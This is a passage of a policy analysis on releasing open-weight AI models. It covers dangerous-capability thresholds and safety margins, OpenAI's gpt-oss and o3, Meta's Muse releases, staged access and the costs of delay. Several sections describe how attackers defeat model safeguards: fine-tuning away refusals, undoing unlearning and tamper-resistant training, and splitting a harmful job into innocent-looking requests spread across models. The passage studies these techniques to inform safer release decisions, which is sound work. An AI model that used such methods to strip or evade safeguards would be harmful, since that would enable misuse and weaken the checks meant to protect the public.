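Developers could also keep a running total and agree, for example, that once open models have gained 10 points over the best one available on a given date, any further release needs a full review. DeepSeek records a cumulative contribution for each risk, but the total works only if it includes every developer's releases. If four companies each raised the best open model's score by 5 points in turn and counted only their own releases, none would reach the limit, even though open models had gained 20 points.

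The most sensible rule is to withhold any model above the ceiling and to judge models below it by their marginal risk. This rule is harder to defend when someone has already published a model above the ceiling, because withholding a second one then protects much less. But the second model may be cheaper to run or easier to alter, so its developer should have to show that it adds no risk before publishing it.

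### The comparison with o3

OpenAI's case on absolute risk relied heavily on o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most tests, so OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss should be below High too. This argument depends on o3's rating being correct, and o3 seems to have been very near the limit.

In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below High in all three areas. By June the company was warning that more dangerous models were coming, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. In that system's card, OpenAI described its previous models as "already on the cusp" of High. OpenAI applied the rising-baseline objection to its own hosted models, explaining that each recent improvement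 might look minor but that several together could take a model across the threshold.

ChatGPT agent was not far ahead of o3. SecureBio judged it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that don't depend on finding and combining many sources. On ten hard biology questions that needed a thorough literature search, and that o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would have got four or more right about 5% of the time. The agent did no better than earlier models on OpenAI's virology test. But SecureBio found it more accurate than o3 at identifying practical ways to cause harm. Seven outside experts thought it could help some users considerably, though its mistakes could also set a semi-experienced person back by months.

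OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards anyway. Fortune (2025) quoted a defender of the decision who thought releasing the system without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for gpt-5-thinking, which it launched two days after gpt-oss.

| 2025 | Model | Form of release | OpenAI's decision on biology |
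|---|---|---|---|
| April | o3 | Hosted | Below High |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | Hosted | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 5 August | gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | Below High, even after malicious fine-tuning |
| 7 August | gpt-5-thinking | Hosted | Treated as High, as a precaution |

These decisions are consistent with each other. If the threshold was somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT agent, gpt-oss was below it, because it was slightly weaker than o3. Its scores also already included some of what an attacker could add, since it had received specialised biology training that o3 had not received for the comparison. gpt-oss also reads only text, which OpenAI thought would limit its usefulness in laboratory work that depends on seeing things.

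But the distance was small and uncertain. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was level with o3 on SecureBio's automated tests and a point ahead on tacit knowledge. o3's own scores were uncertain too. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert's 42%, but o3 fell below the expert after OpenAI removed more of the contamination from the test. An attacker may also need help with only one difficult step, and then it matters little that a model is weaker on average.

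A High rating let OpenAI go on selling ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards, but it would in effect have stopped the release of gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore had a stronger incentive to avoid a High rating for gpt-oss, which it couldn't take back, than for its hosted models, which it could still fix after launch. It would have been better to measure how far gpt-oss was below ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had just decided to treat as High, and to require a stated gap. OpenAI published no such gap. Its tests support concluding that gpt-oss was probably below High, but not that it was comfortably below.

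### How large the margin should be

The error ranges that developers publish are often too narrow to use as a safety margin. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI warns that its 95% ranges mainly reflect chance variation when a model attempts the same questions again. They don't fully account for how much harder or easier a different set of questions might be, which can matter a lot when a test has only a few dozen questions. Even so, Wallace and colleagues reported ranges several percentage points wide on some tests.

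How much error to allow for depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $B$ be the benefit of publishing a model that turns out to be below the limit, $L$ the harm from publishing one that turns out to be above it, and $p$ the probability that the candidate is above. Publishing is worthwhile when $(1-p)B > pL$, or

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If $L$ is nine times $B$, the developer can accept a 10% chance of being over the limit, which requires a margin of 6.4 points. If $L$ is 99 times $B$, it can accept only a 1% chance, which requires 11.6 points. Making the harm eleven times worse less than doubles the margin, so a developer can get a usable answer from a very rough estimate of the harm. The bell curve is an optimistic assumption, though, because large mistakes, such as overlooking a whole method of attack,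 are probably more common than it implies.

A developer can estimate later gains by taking a model it published a year ago, fine-tuning and testing it with today's methods, and comparing the result with the original score. The difference is a rough guide to what the next model will gain in its first year. The developer then has to decide how many years the margin should cover, since people can keep the weights indefinitely.

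The margin should also exclude gains that the test score already includes. Wallace and colleagues had already trained gpt-oss to browse the web, so their score included that improvement. The margin still needed to cover gains from better software for long tasks and from restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, because their tests included neither. A developer that does more thorough worst-case tests can justify a smaller margin, which is a good reason to pay for them.

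Attackers can also combine models. Since gpt-oss can't read images, they could have another model describe a photograph for it. Wallace and colleagues say that combining gpt-oss with other models might have raised its scores, and they cite research on splitting a harmful job into requests that look safe. An attacker could send the innocent-looking parts to a stronger hosted model and keep the rest for the open one.

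Testers can measure this directly by attempting the tasks with the best models already available, then again with the candidate added. That would also measure marginal risk better than comparing the models' separate scores. In the four-release example, adding 3 points for combinations would raise the margin from 14 to 17. The first release would then fail as well, since 45 plus 17 is 62.

### DeepSeek's documented margin

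DeepSeek requires a documented safety margin before it publishes the weights of an L3 model, but doesn't say how large the margin must be. 观察者网 reports that the red-line analysis covers five kinds of red line and defines risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the ability the model provides. A model's distance from a line defined this way has no obvious unit. DeepSeek can't control who runs published weights or where, so it has to assume the most dangerous users and environments, and the margin has to come entirely from what the model can't do.

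One assessor might call a margin adequate because they see less than a 1% chance that anyone will push the model over the limit within two years, even with fine-tuning. Another might call it adequate because the unmodified model scored a few points below the limit last week. Both would satisfy a rule that requires only an adequate margin on record. DeepSeek also applies the requirement only to L3, so its ethics committee could approve an L2 model that is just below the limit.

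DeepSeek has a reasonable motive for leaving out a number, since a fixed one encourages developers to train for the test, and experts can consider evidence that scores miss. But DeepSeek could keep the policy flexible and still, before its experts see a candidate model's results, have them write down the acceptable probability of crossing the limit, the period that probability covers and the improvements they expect. It would then be much harder for them to choose a margin that happens to fit the model.

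### Benefits to defenders

Publishing weights can also reduce harm, and both DeepSeek and Thinking Machines include this in the judgement. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek notes that defenders can run an open model on their own systems and that the open-source community can build safety tools with it. 智东西 adds that DeepSeek sees open models as a way to depend less on any single point of failure. A hospital that can't send its code or network logs to an outside company could run an open model itself to search them for weaknesses.

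The best argument for counting these benefits is that closed release may restrict defenders more than attackers. A criminal will try to get around a hosted model's safeguards or use someone else's account, while a law-abiding security team will accept a refusal. If attackers already have roughly what they need, publishing the weights mostly helps defenders.

The best argument against release is that attackers and defenders get the weights on the same day, and attackers can act sooner because they need only one unpatched system, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and wait for everyone to install it. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to Anthropic, found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks without human guidance. If everyone had received that model at once,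 many attacks could have begun before the fixes reached most users. Thinking Machines considers the overall effect of open weights on security uncertain, and concludes that developers shouldn't release weights indiscriminately.

Defenders are worse off in biology than in cybersecurity. A model may help researchers design a vaccine, but nobody can manufacture and distribute a vaccine as fast as a software update. A model's benefit to defenders should therefore count for much more when the worry is a cyberattack than when it is a biological weapon.

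Developers should also compare the benefit with what defenders already have, as they do for the risk. Finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it, so if a candidate adds almost nothing for attackers because equally good open models exist, it probably adds little for defenders either. Developers shouldn't count help that defenders could get just as well from a hosted version.

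A real defensive benefit raises $B$, so it is a good reason to accept a somewhat smaller margin for a model below the ceiling. Above the ceiling, the possible harm is very large and the benefit is usually only a forecast, which makes it a poor reason to publish. A limit that ignores benefits could in theory block a model that would prevent more attacks than it enabled. A developer that believes it has such a model can test this by giving defenders access first and counting the flaws they fix.

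## The choices other than immediate release

A developer that decides not to publish a model's weights now can offer the model as a service and publish a weaker one instead. It can also widen access in stages, alter the weights, publish a smaller or earlier version, or cancel the release. Some of these options work well together. In 2026, for example, Meta kept its strongest models closed and published an older one after training it further to resist misuse.

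### A closed model and a weaker open one

On 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that the biggest risk from AI is that one company or government gains too much power over it. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said it would publish the weights of a version of its Muse Spark 1.2 model in the coming weeks. The promise sounds looser in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), which mentions only a way for developers to access the model.

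Meta released the weights 66 days later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. Three days earlier, it had launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which nobody outside the company can download. Meta offers Muse Wonder through its API and its coding product, Muse Code, and only Muse Code subscribers can use Muse Wonder Full.

Meta can rely on service safeguards for Muse Wonder, and can still withdraw it, because the model stays closed. Publishing Muse Spark Open gives researchers and businesses a capable model that they can inspect, alter and run themselves. This arrangement suits a developer whose best model is near or above a limit and who has another model clearly below it. The developer has to test both models, because the open one needs to be safe enough on its own.

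Muse Spark Open is weaker than Muse Wonder but still large, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 816 GB, which fits in the computers' combined 1,024 GB. No one can monitor a person who runs the model at home this way.

### What Meta has shown about Muse Spark Open

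Meta tested the model under its scaling framework and announced that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta also reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it had measured. It didn't give danger scores in the announcement or say how far below the thresholds the model was. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so it released the weights before the full report.

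The extra safety training that Meta gave the open version may not last. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a team at Meta announced that its training software supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open from the first day. Developers need such software to adapt the model, but anyone can also use it to train away the model's refusals. The model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends adding further guardrails suited to each use. This is good advice for companies building products, but an attacker who wants to remove the refusals will ignore it.

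Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cites the model's strong record of refusing hazardous requests in chemistry and biology as a reason for releasing it within the Meta AI service, where Meta hosts it. That argument would be much weaker for a model people can download, so the most useful number in the promised evaluation report would be Muse Spark Open's score after Meta's own staff had tried to make it dangerous.

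It also matters how much of the closed model people can rebuild from the open one. PyTorch reports that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had kept closed. The base model is the result of pre-training, so by withholding version 1.3 Meta protects only its post-training, and a well-funded group could probably repeat some of that. Muse Wonder is better protected because Meta built it on a larger and stronger base. In Meta's tests, Muse Wonder Full also did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted.

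Even so, others can copy some of a hosted model's ability by training their own model on its answers, a practice called *distillation*. In his essay, Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. A developer that relies on the gap in ability between its closed and open models should measure that gap again from time to time, using open models that others have improved.

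Meta faced an easier decision than some developers would face. Lambert places Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in general ability and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so people could already download models at least as strong. If Muse Spark Open had been the strongest open model in the world, Meta would have needed much better evidence to justify publishing it.

### Safety or business?

Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, cited safety and capability as the reasons the company generally doesn't open-source its best models, according to Sina's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) gives the reasons as security and performance. The second reason is ambiguous under either wording, because a more capable model can do more harm but is also worth more money if competitors can't copy it.

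Wang's rule depends on a model's rank within Meta, while a safety rule would depend on what the model can do. The two give the same answer for Muse Wonder if it is both Meta's best model and its most dangerous. They would differ if Meta's best model were clearly below every threshold, because only a safety rule would allow Meta to publish it. They would also differ on a second-best model near a threshold, which only Wang's rule would allow Meta to publish.

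Muse Spark 1.3 is a more informative case. It was no longer Meta's best model by 15 October, so Wang's rule doesn't explain why it stayed closed. Meta may have needed more time to give it the extra safety training. Meta may also have wanted to keep selling something better than the version that other companies could host.

Some evidence supports both motives. The extra training on Muse Spark Open probably reduced its general ability a little, as Lambert estimates, and a company that cared only about adoption would have had little reason to accept that. But the licence requires a company with revenue above \$20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta before deploying the model in its products. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta turned back to open models partly to regain momentum and reassure investors. It adds that openness gives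 Meta a political argument for government support.

Kitson also links the release to the European AI Act's exemption for open-source models. This motive is less convincing because the revenue limit and acceptable-use policy in Meta's licence probably disqualify the model.

Sina contrasts Wang's rule with a remark Zuckerberg had made on a podcast five weeks earlier, that it was extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models and not make them public. Zuckerberg may have meant models that companies use only internally. If so, his remark is compatible with keeping Muse Wonder's weights closed, because Meta offered the model to outside developers on the day it was announced.

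Outsiders can't tell from this which motive was decisive. Meta could make that clearer by rating Muse Wonder under its framework as if it planned to publish the weights. A rating of High or Critical would justify closed release on safety grounds, whatever the business reasons. If the rating were well within the moderate range, the decision would be mainly commercial. That would be legitimate, but Meta shouldn't describe it as caution.

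### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI's language model GPT-2, announced on 14 February 2019, is the best-known early example of a staged release. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
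| 14 February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 over 264 days. Several institutions studied the model during that time. Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found its text, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. The company found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the published versions.

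OpenAI said it was more inclined to publish the largest version because people found its text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, a difference of 0.19 points. But OpenAI had itself published the 774-million version less than three months earlier, and the largest version scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version. A staged release can produce the same rising baseline as a series of releases by rival companies. A developer can avoid this by comparing every stage with what was available before the first one.

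The delay also gave less protection towards the end. In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which they trained with about \$50,000 worth of cloud computing. Few people could copy one of today's largest models so cheaply, but several companies now publish strong models, which weakens the protection from a delay in much the same way.

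GPT-2's staged release is an imperfect precedent for a model that might help with a weapon. Each of the four stages released weights permanently, so OpenAI could stop the process but couldn't withdraw what it had already published. The smaller versions helped predict how persuasive the largest would be, because persuasiveness rose fairly smoothly with size. Dangerous skills can rise much more abruptly, as when the hacking score more than doubled between two of Moonshot's Kimi models. When that can happen, a harmless small version is poor evidence that the large one is harmless too.

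### Stages of access instead of stages of size

Thinking Machines Lab proposed a different kind of staging on 31 July 2026, after it had already published both Inkling models. The developer would keep the full model on its own servers and widen what people can do with it, choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. The company names three means:

- **Monitored API access.** Customers send requests and the developer watches for abuse. This shows how people use the model in practice, and the developer can block an account or change a filter the same day.
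- **Hosted fine-tuning.** Customers train the model on their own data, but the altered weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can inspect the training data and see how much the model's dangerous abilities change.
- **Vetted defenders.** People who protect computer systems, for example, get access after the developer has checked who they are. They can repair flaws before attackers have the same model.

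The developer can reverse any of these choices until it publishes the weights, a large advantage over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. These choices suit a model near a danger threshold for cyberattacks particularly well, because defenders can use the time to prepare. They suit a model with biological risks less well, because defences against those improve much more slowly.

A staged release needs people to do the monitoring and vetting, and a written condition for each step. Without one, the developer will tend to move to the next step when the sales team is ready. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest here, because it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker.

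A stage without incidents proves less than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 customers use a hosted model for two months, the developer would notice any serious misuse, and there is none. At 95% confidence, the share of such customers who would misuse the model could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.3\%.$$

Among a million people who download the weights, that would be up to 3,000. The real figure could be higher, because vetted customers are more trustworthy than the general public and people who are monitored have a reason to behave. The developer should therefore use the stages to measure what the model can do and strengthen defences, and place little weight on the absence of abuse.

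Since hosted fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, the developer also has to test customers' altered copies regularly to know which ones to withdraw.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need access to learn, but that every widening of access also adds people who could misuse the model. It says the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. To see how a developer might set the length of a stage, suppose a candidate model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access halve the number of unrepaired flaws every 30 days. They repair 500 flaws in the first month, 250 in the second and 125 in the third. The case for another month gets weaker each time, especially if a rival is likely to publish a similar model soon. If defenders repair almost nothing in the first month, they need more help, and just extending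 the stage won't do much.

### Altering the weights

A developer can also try to make the model less dangerous before publishing its weights. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, try to remove particular knowledge from the weights (*unlearning*), or use *tamper-resistant training*, which aims to make later harmful fine-tuning fail. If one of these methods worked and lasted, it would solve much of the problem, because every copy would include the protection.

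The best results so far come from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out texts about potentially dangerous biology. These models resisted harmful further training more than ten times as long as models with protections added afterwards, and their general abilities didn't suffer noticeably. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

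A developer can't filter a finished model's training data without retraining from scratch, and the methods that can be applied to finished models have held up badly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small amount of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. These methods seem to mostly hide knowledge, leaving much of it in the weights. Tamper-resistant training has had similar problems. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined published defences and found that small changes to the test could make a defence that had looked durable fail. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that current defences fail within minutes, which suggests that the problem remains.

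One method lies between repairing the old model and training a new one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppressed an unwanted ability, then trained a partly reset copy of the model to imitate the result. The copy learns the altered model's behavior without inheriting all the knowledge hidden in its weights. On small language and arithmetic tasks, retraining the copy in the unwanted ability was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Training the copy took 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train from scratch. These results may not carry over to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and a danger as broad as hacking, but the method is the most promising option for a developer that discovers the problem late.

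Removing dangerous knowledge from a model works best when that knowledge is specialised. A model can do well at chemistry homework without being able to explain how to make a nerve agent. The skills used in cyberattacks overlap heavily with ordinary programming, so removing them is likely to make the model worse at programming too. Thinking Machines is researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, which it describes as an open question. Web access weakens the protection further, because the model may be able to look up the facts that were removed.

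The developer should count only the part of a reduction that remains after its own staff try to undo it. Suppose a candidate scores 50 on a test where the limit is 60 and the safety margin is 14 points, so it must score below 46 to be clearly under the limit. The developer alters the weights and the score falls to 40. Its staff then fine-tune the altered model as an attacker would, and the score rises to 48. The lasting reduction is only two points, and the candidate is still near the limit. If the score had risen only to 44, the developer could have published.

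Altering the weights is a reasonable first attempt for a model that is slightly too close to a risk limit in a narrow field of knowledge. It is a poor choice when time is short, because the developer must repeat the worst-case tests on the altered version. Even when it doesn't stop experts, it may stop casual misuse, so it is worth doing even for a model that is already safe enough to publish.

### Publishing a smaller or earlier version

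Meta also published a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of Zuckerberg's essay. It has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 GB of memory. Meta compressed it to under 20 GB, so it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta trained it on data generated by its Muse Spark models. It beat two open models of similar size on half of about two dozen benchmarks. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the model's chemical and biological risk no higher than moderate.

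A smaller model usually contains less knowledge, which helps most when the danger depends on rare facts or very long chains of reasoning. A developer who trains it on a larger model's output can also leave out dangerous subjects, for example by generating many examples of coding and report-writing but none of virology.

A smaller model isn't always less dangerous, though. Inkling-Small, for example, outscored the full Inkling at repairing software. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers may also have learned more than the developer intended. The developer therefore has to run worst-case tests on the small version too. These tests are cheaper because fine-tuning a small model takes less computing.

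The developer could instead release an earlier version if the worrying ability appeared late in post-training, for instance when the model learned to use hacking tools. A copy saved before that stage may be clearly below the limit. An attacker can try to add the missing stage, but the developer can estimate how hard that would be from the data, skilled work and computing the stage required. If the danger comes from pre-training, every later version has the same underlying knowledge, so releasing one from a few months earlier would do almost nothing to reduce the danger.

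The substitute also has to be good enough for people to want it. Otherwise they will download a stronger model from someone else, perhaps one with weaker protections.

### Cancelling the release

If a candidate is well above a limit and no alteration holds, the developer can decide never to publish its weights. This gives the strongest protection against misuse by downloaders, and it doesn't depend on filters or on guesses about future attackers. The developer can still offer the model as a service if the safeguards on that service are good enough. Otherwise, it can use the model internally under strict controls or delete it.

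A decision to cancel a release should specify which models it covers. Meta withheld Llama 2 34B but soon published a programming model derived from it. If a candidate is dangerous, publishing a specialised version like that could release the capabilities the developer meant to withhold. The cancellation should therefore cover fine-tuned versions of the candidate and require worst-case tests for any open model trained on its output.

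The weights of a cancelled model also remain worth stealing. Deleting them ends that risk but prevents safety researchers from studying them to find out where the dangerous ability came from and which tests missed it. A sensible compromise is to keep one well-guarded copy for a fixed period, give a few outside researchers supervised access, and then delete the copy unless someone can justify keeping it longer.

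Cancelling the release only because tests are incomplete is a mistake, since the developer can wait for the results and still cancel afterwards. An open-ended hold can also be a mistake if nobody is working on the problem. The release is then effectively cancelled without anyone having decided to cancel it, and a later executive may publish the model without knowing why it was held back. A hold should have a review date and a named person who must report what has changed.

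### Matching the choice to the finding

The developer's next step depends on whether the test results are close to the limit or unclear. If the tests worked well and the model is close to the limit, running them again is unlikely to help, so the developer has to change the model, the defences around it or the form of release. If a required test is unfinished or two good tests disagree, more testing is the obvious next step, and it's too early to choose a permanent alternative.

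| Finding after worst-case tests | First choice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the limit, with the safety margin included | Publish, after checking what the model adds to existing open ones | A change to the weights or tools after the tests |
| Near the limit | Keep the weights closed, widen hosted access in stages, and publish a weaker model that is clearly below | An alteration that survives attack, or new evidence that allows a smaller margin |
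| Above the limit | Offer it only as a service if the safeguards are sufficient; otherwise keep it in-house or cancel | An altered version that passes the full tests again |
| Unclear | Hold the weights, finish the tests and give outside testers access | A result that moves the model into one of the other rows |

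## What delay, cancellation and closed release cost

Holding a model back has drawbacks even when it is the right decision. The decision should depend on the consequences that the developer can still change. The money spent on training, which may be the developer's first concern, should not affect the decision because it is a *sunk cost*, already spent whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

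### The training bill

OpenAI used 2.1 million Nvidia H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, and the cost can be roughly estimated from rental prices. An H100 on a one-year contract cost \$1.70 an hour in October 2025, shortly after the model's release, and \$2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at \$2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

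| Price of a chip-hour | Date of the price | Rent for 2.1 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| \$1.70 | October 2025 | \$3.6 million |
| \$2.35 | March 2026 | \$4.9 million |
| \$2.74 | October 2026 | \$5.8 million |

The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed just over a tenth as many hours. These sums leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and OpenAI probably doesn't pay market rent, so the true cost of developing the model was higher and is hard to estimate. But even a much larger figure wouldn't affect whether publishing the weights is a good idea.

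The training bill matters only if the developer would have to pay it again, for instance to retrain the model on better-filtered data. The developer should count that future cost at today's price. Repeating the gpt-oss-120b run at the October 2026 price would cost about 60% more than at the price a year earlier.

A developer that keeps a model closed can still sell access to it, use it internally, or train a smaller model on its output. The loss from not publishing is therefore the value of publishing minus the value of the best alternative.

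### Costs the decision can still change

**Users.** Some people who wanted to download the model will wait for it, while others will choose another and may not come back. How many come back depends on how hard it is to switch. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the ten most used open models each month on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models through one connection. Meta had 37.4% of open-model use there in January 2025, but by August it had no model in the top ten. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% by January. OpenRouter's customers can return as quickly as they leave, but a company that has fine-tuned a model and built it into a product is much slower to switch.

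Worst-case tests require skilled staff and chips. Running 1,000 H100s for three weeks would use 504,000 chip-hours and cost about \$1.4 million at the October 2026 price. The chips may also be hard to get. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out, so a developer might have to divert chips from paying customers or from work on its next model.

People who need their own copy of a model lose access when its weights are delayed or withheld. A clinic that can't send patient records to an outside server, for example, would lose something from even a short delay. OpenAI expected gpt-oss to be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost limit what people can use. On its test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b came close to the hosted model o3, and gpt-oss-20b can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek's release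 policy also lists keeping data under the user's control among the benefits of open weights.

**Safety research.** DeepSeek also expects outside researchers to examine and verify the behaviour of open models. With a hosted model, they can usually only send requests and read the answers. They can't look at its internal activity, measure how fast fine-tuning removes its refusals, or keep an unchanged copy to repeat an experiment a year later. A three-week delay does little harm to this work, but cancelling the release prevents it for that model unless the developer gives researchers supervised access. They can study a similar open model if there is one, but it may lack the ability that made the developer cancel.

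**Reputation.** Sam Altman admitted in early 2025 that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune (2025), which made another postponement awkward. A delay can also improve a company's reputation if it publishes good tests afterwards. Nobody has measured which effect was larger for OpenAI. A developer whose published model is used in a serious attack would almost certainly suffer more than one that launched three weeks late.

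### What the gpt-oss delay cost

OpenAI's rivals were unusually busy during the July 2025 delay. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about new models, listed nine Chinese open models released that month:

| July 2025 | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion |
| 21 | Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 235 billion |
| 22 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 480 billion |
| 25 | Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 235 billion |
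| 28 | GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5 Air | 355 and 106 billion |
| 29 to 31 | Three Qwen3-30B models | 30 billion each |

If OpenAI had launched in the week it planned, only Kimi K2 would have come out before gpt-oss. Qwen's first July model would have followed gpt-oss by three to seven days, depending on the launch day. The rivals closest in size, GLM-4.5 Air (about as large as gpt-oss-120b) and the 30-billion-parameter models (somewhat larger than gpt-oss-20b), came out later. By delaying, OpenAI gave up a lead over them of between ten days and a little over two weeks.

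gpt-oss became popular despite its late launch. By 23 May 2026, people had downloaded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, 37.8 million times and the smaller one 68.3 million times, according to Lambert and Brand. Each was first in its size class, and the larger model had about six times as many downloads as the next in its class. Lambert and Brand also found that, a week after release, gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. After 180 days, it had 20 times as many. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's two models were getting about as many downloads a month as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026).

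The same figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. The two models had 106.1 million downloads in the 291 days after their release, or about 365,000 a day. A delay of 18 to 22 days at that rate comes to

$$365{,}000 \times 18 \approx 6.6\ \text{million} \quad\text{to}\quad 365{,}000 \times 22 \approx 8.0\ \text{million}$$

downloads. The true loss was probably smaller, because many people will simply have downloaded the model later. A download is also a poor measure of a user. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and run it for thousands of employees.

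OpenAI's delay probably did little to cause the shift from American to Chinese open models. Lambert and Brand found that total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in late July 2025, during the delay. By the end of that month, the Chinese lead was 23 million. At the average rate, a launch in the planned week would have added only 5 or 6 million American downloads by then. Even a much faster start would probably have postponed the crossover by a few weeks at most. Chinese models had been gaining for over a year, and their lead was 428 million by March 2026, long after gpt-oss came out.

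Some well-known customers also announced moves to Chinese models that October, two months after gpt-oss became available, citing speed, price and performance. The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) mentions Airbnb, which preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whose company moved work to Kimi K2. Some of these customers may have made their choice during the summer, before gpt-oss was released, but none is known to have said so.

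No one can tell what the delay gained, either. If OpenAI used the three weeks to improve the model, some of the later downloads are a benefit of waiting. If the extra tests had uncovered a serious danger, the delay would have been worth far more than a few million downloads.

### Competition in 2026

By October 2026, Chinese open models were so far ahead in quality that a Western developer could easily feel it had no time to spare. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models better than the best Western one, excluding two American models released that month, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam. Lambert estimated that those two roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. American models were still behind but had become relevant to users who need strong performance.

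Lambert also found that Western open models get far more use than Chinese models of similar size and ability, although the Chinese models usually come out first. This is good evidence that a delay of a few weeks isn't decisive. But it doesn't show that a Western developer can wait indefinitely, because Lambert compared models of similar ability, and a model released a year late will no longer match its competitors.

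Meta may have lost more users through its licence than through the time it took to release Muse Spark Open. Companies that use the model in a product must display "Built with Muse", and the licence terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. Lambert thinks many users will ignore these terms and that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. He still calls the terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to regain users. A developer worried about losing customers could simplify its licence before it shortens its safety tests.

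In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open models. They asked, among other things, whether American companies are forced to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies were adopting the Chinese models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open model competed on the combination of price and performance customers wanted.

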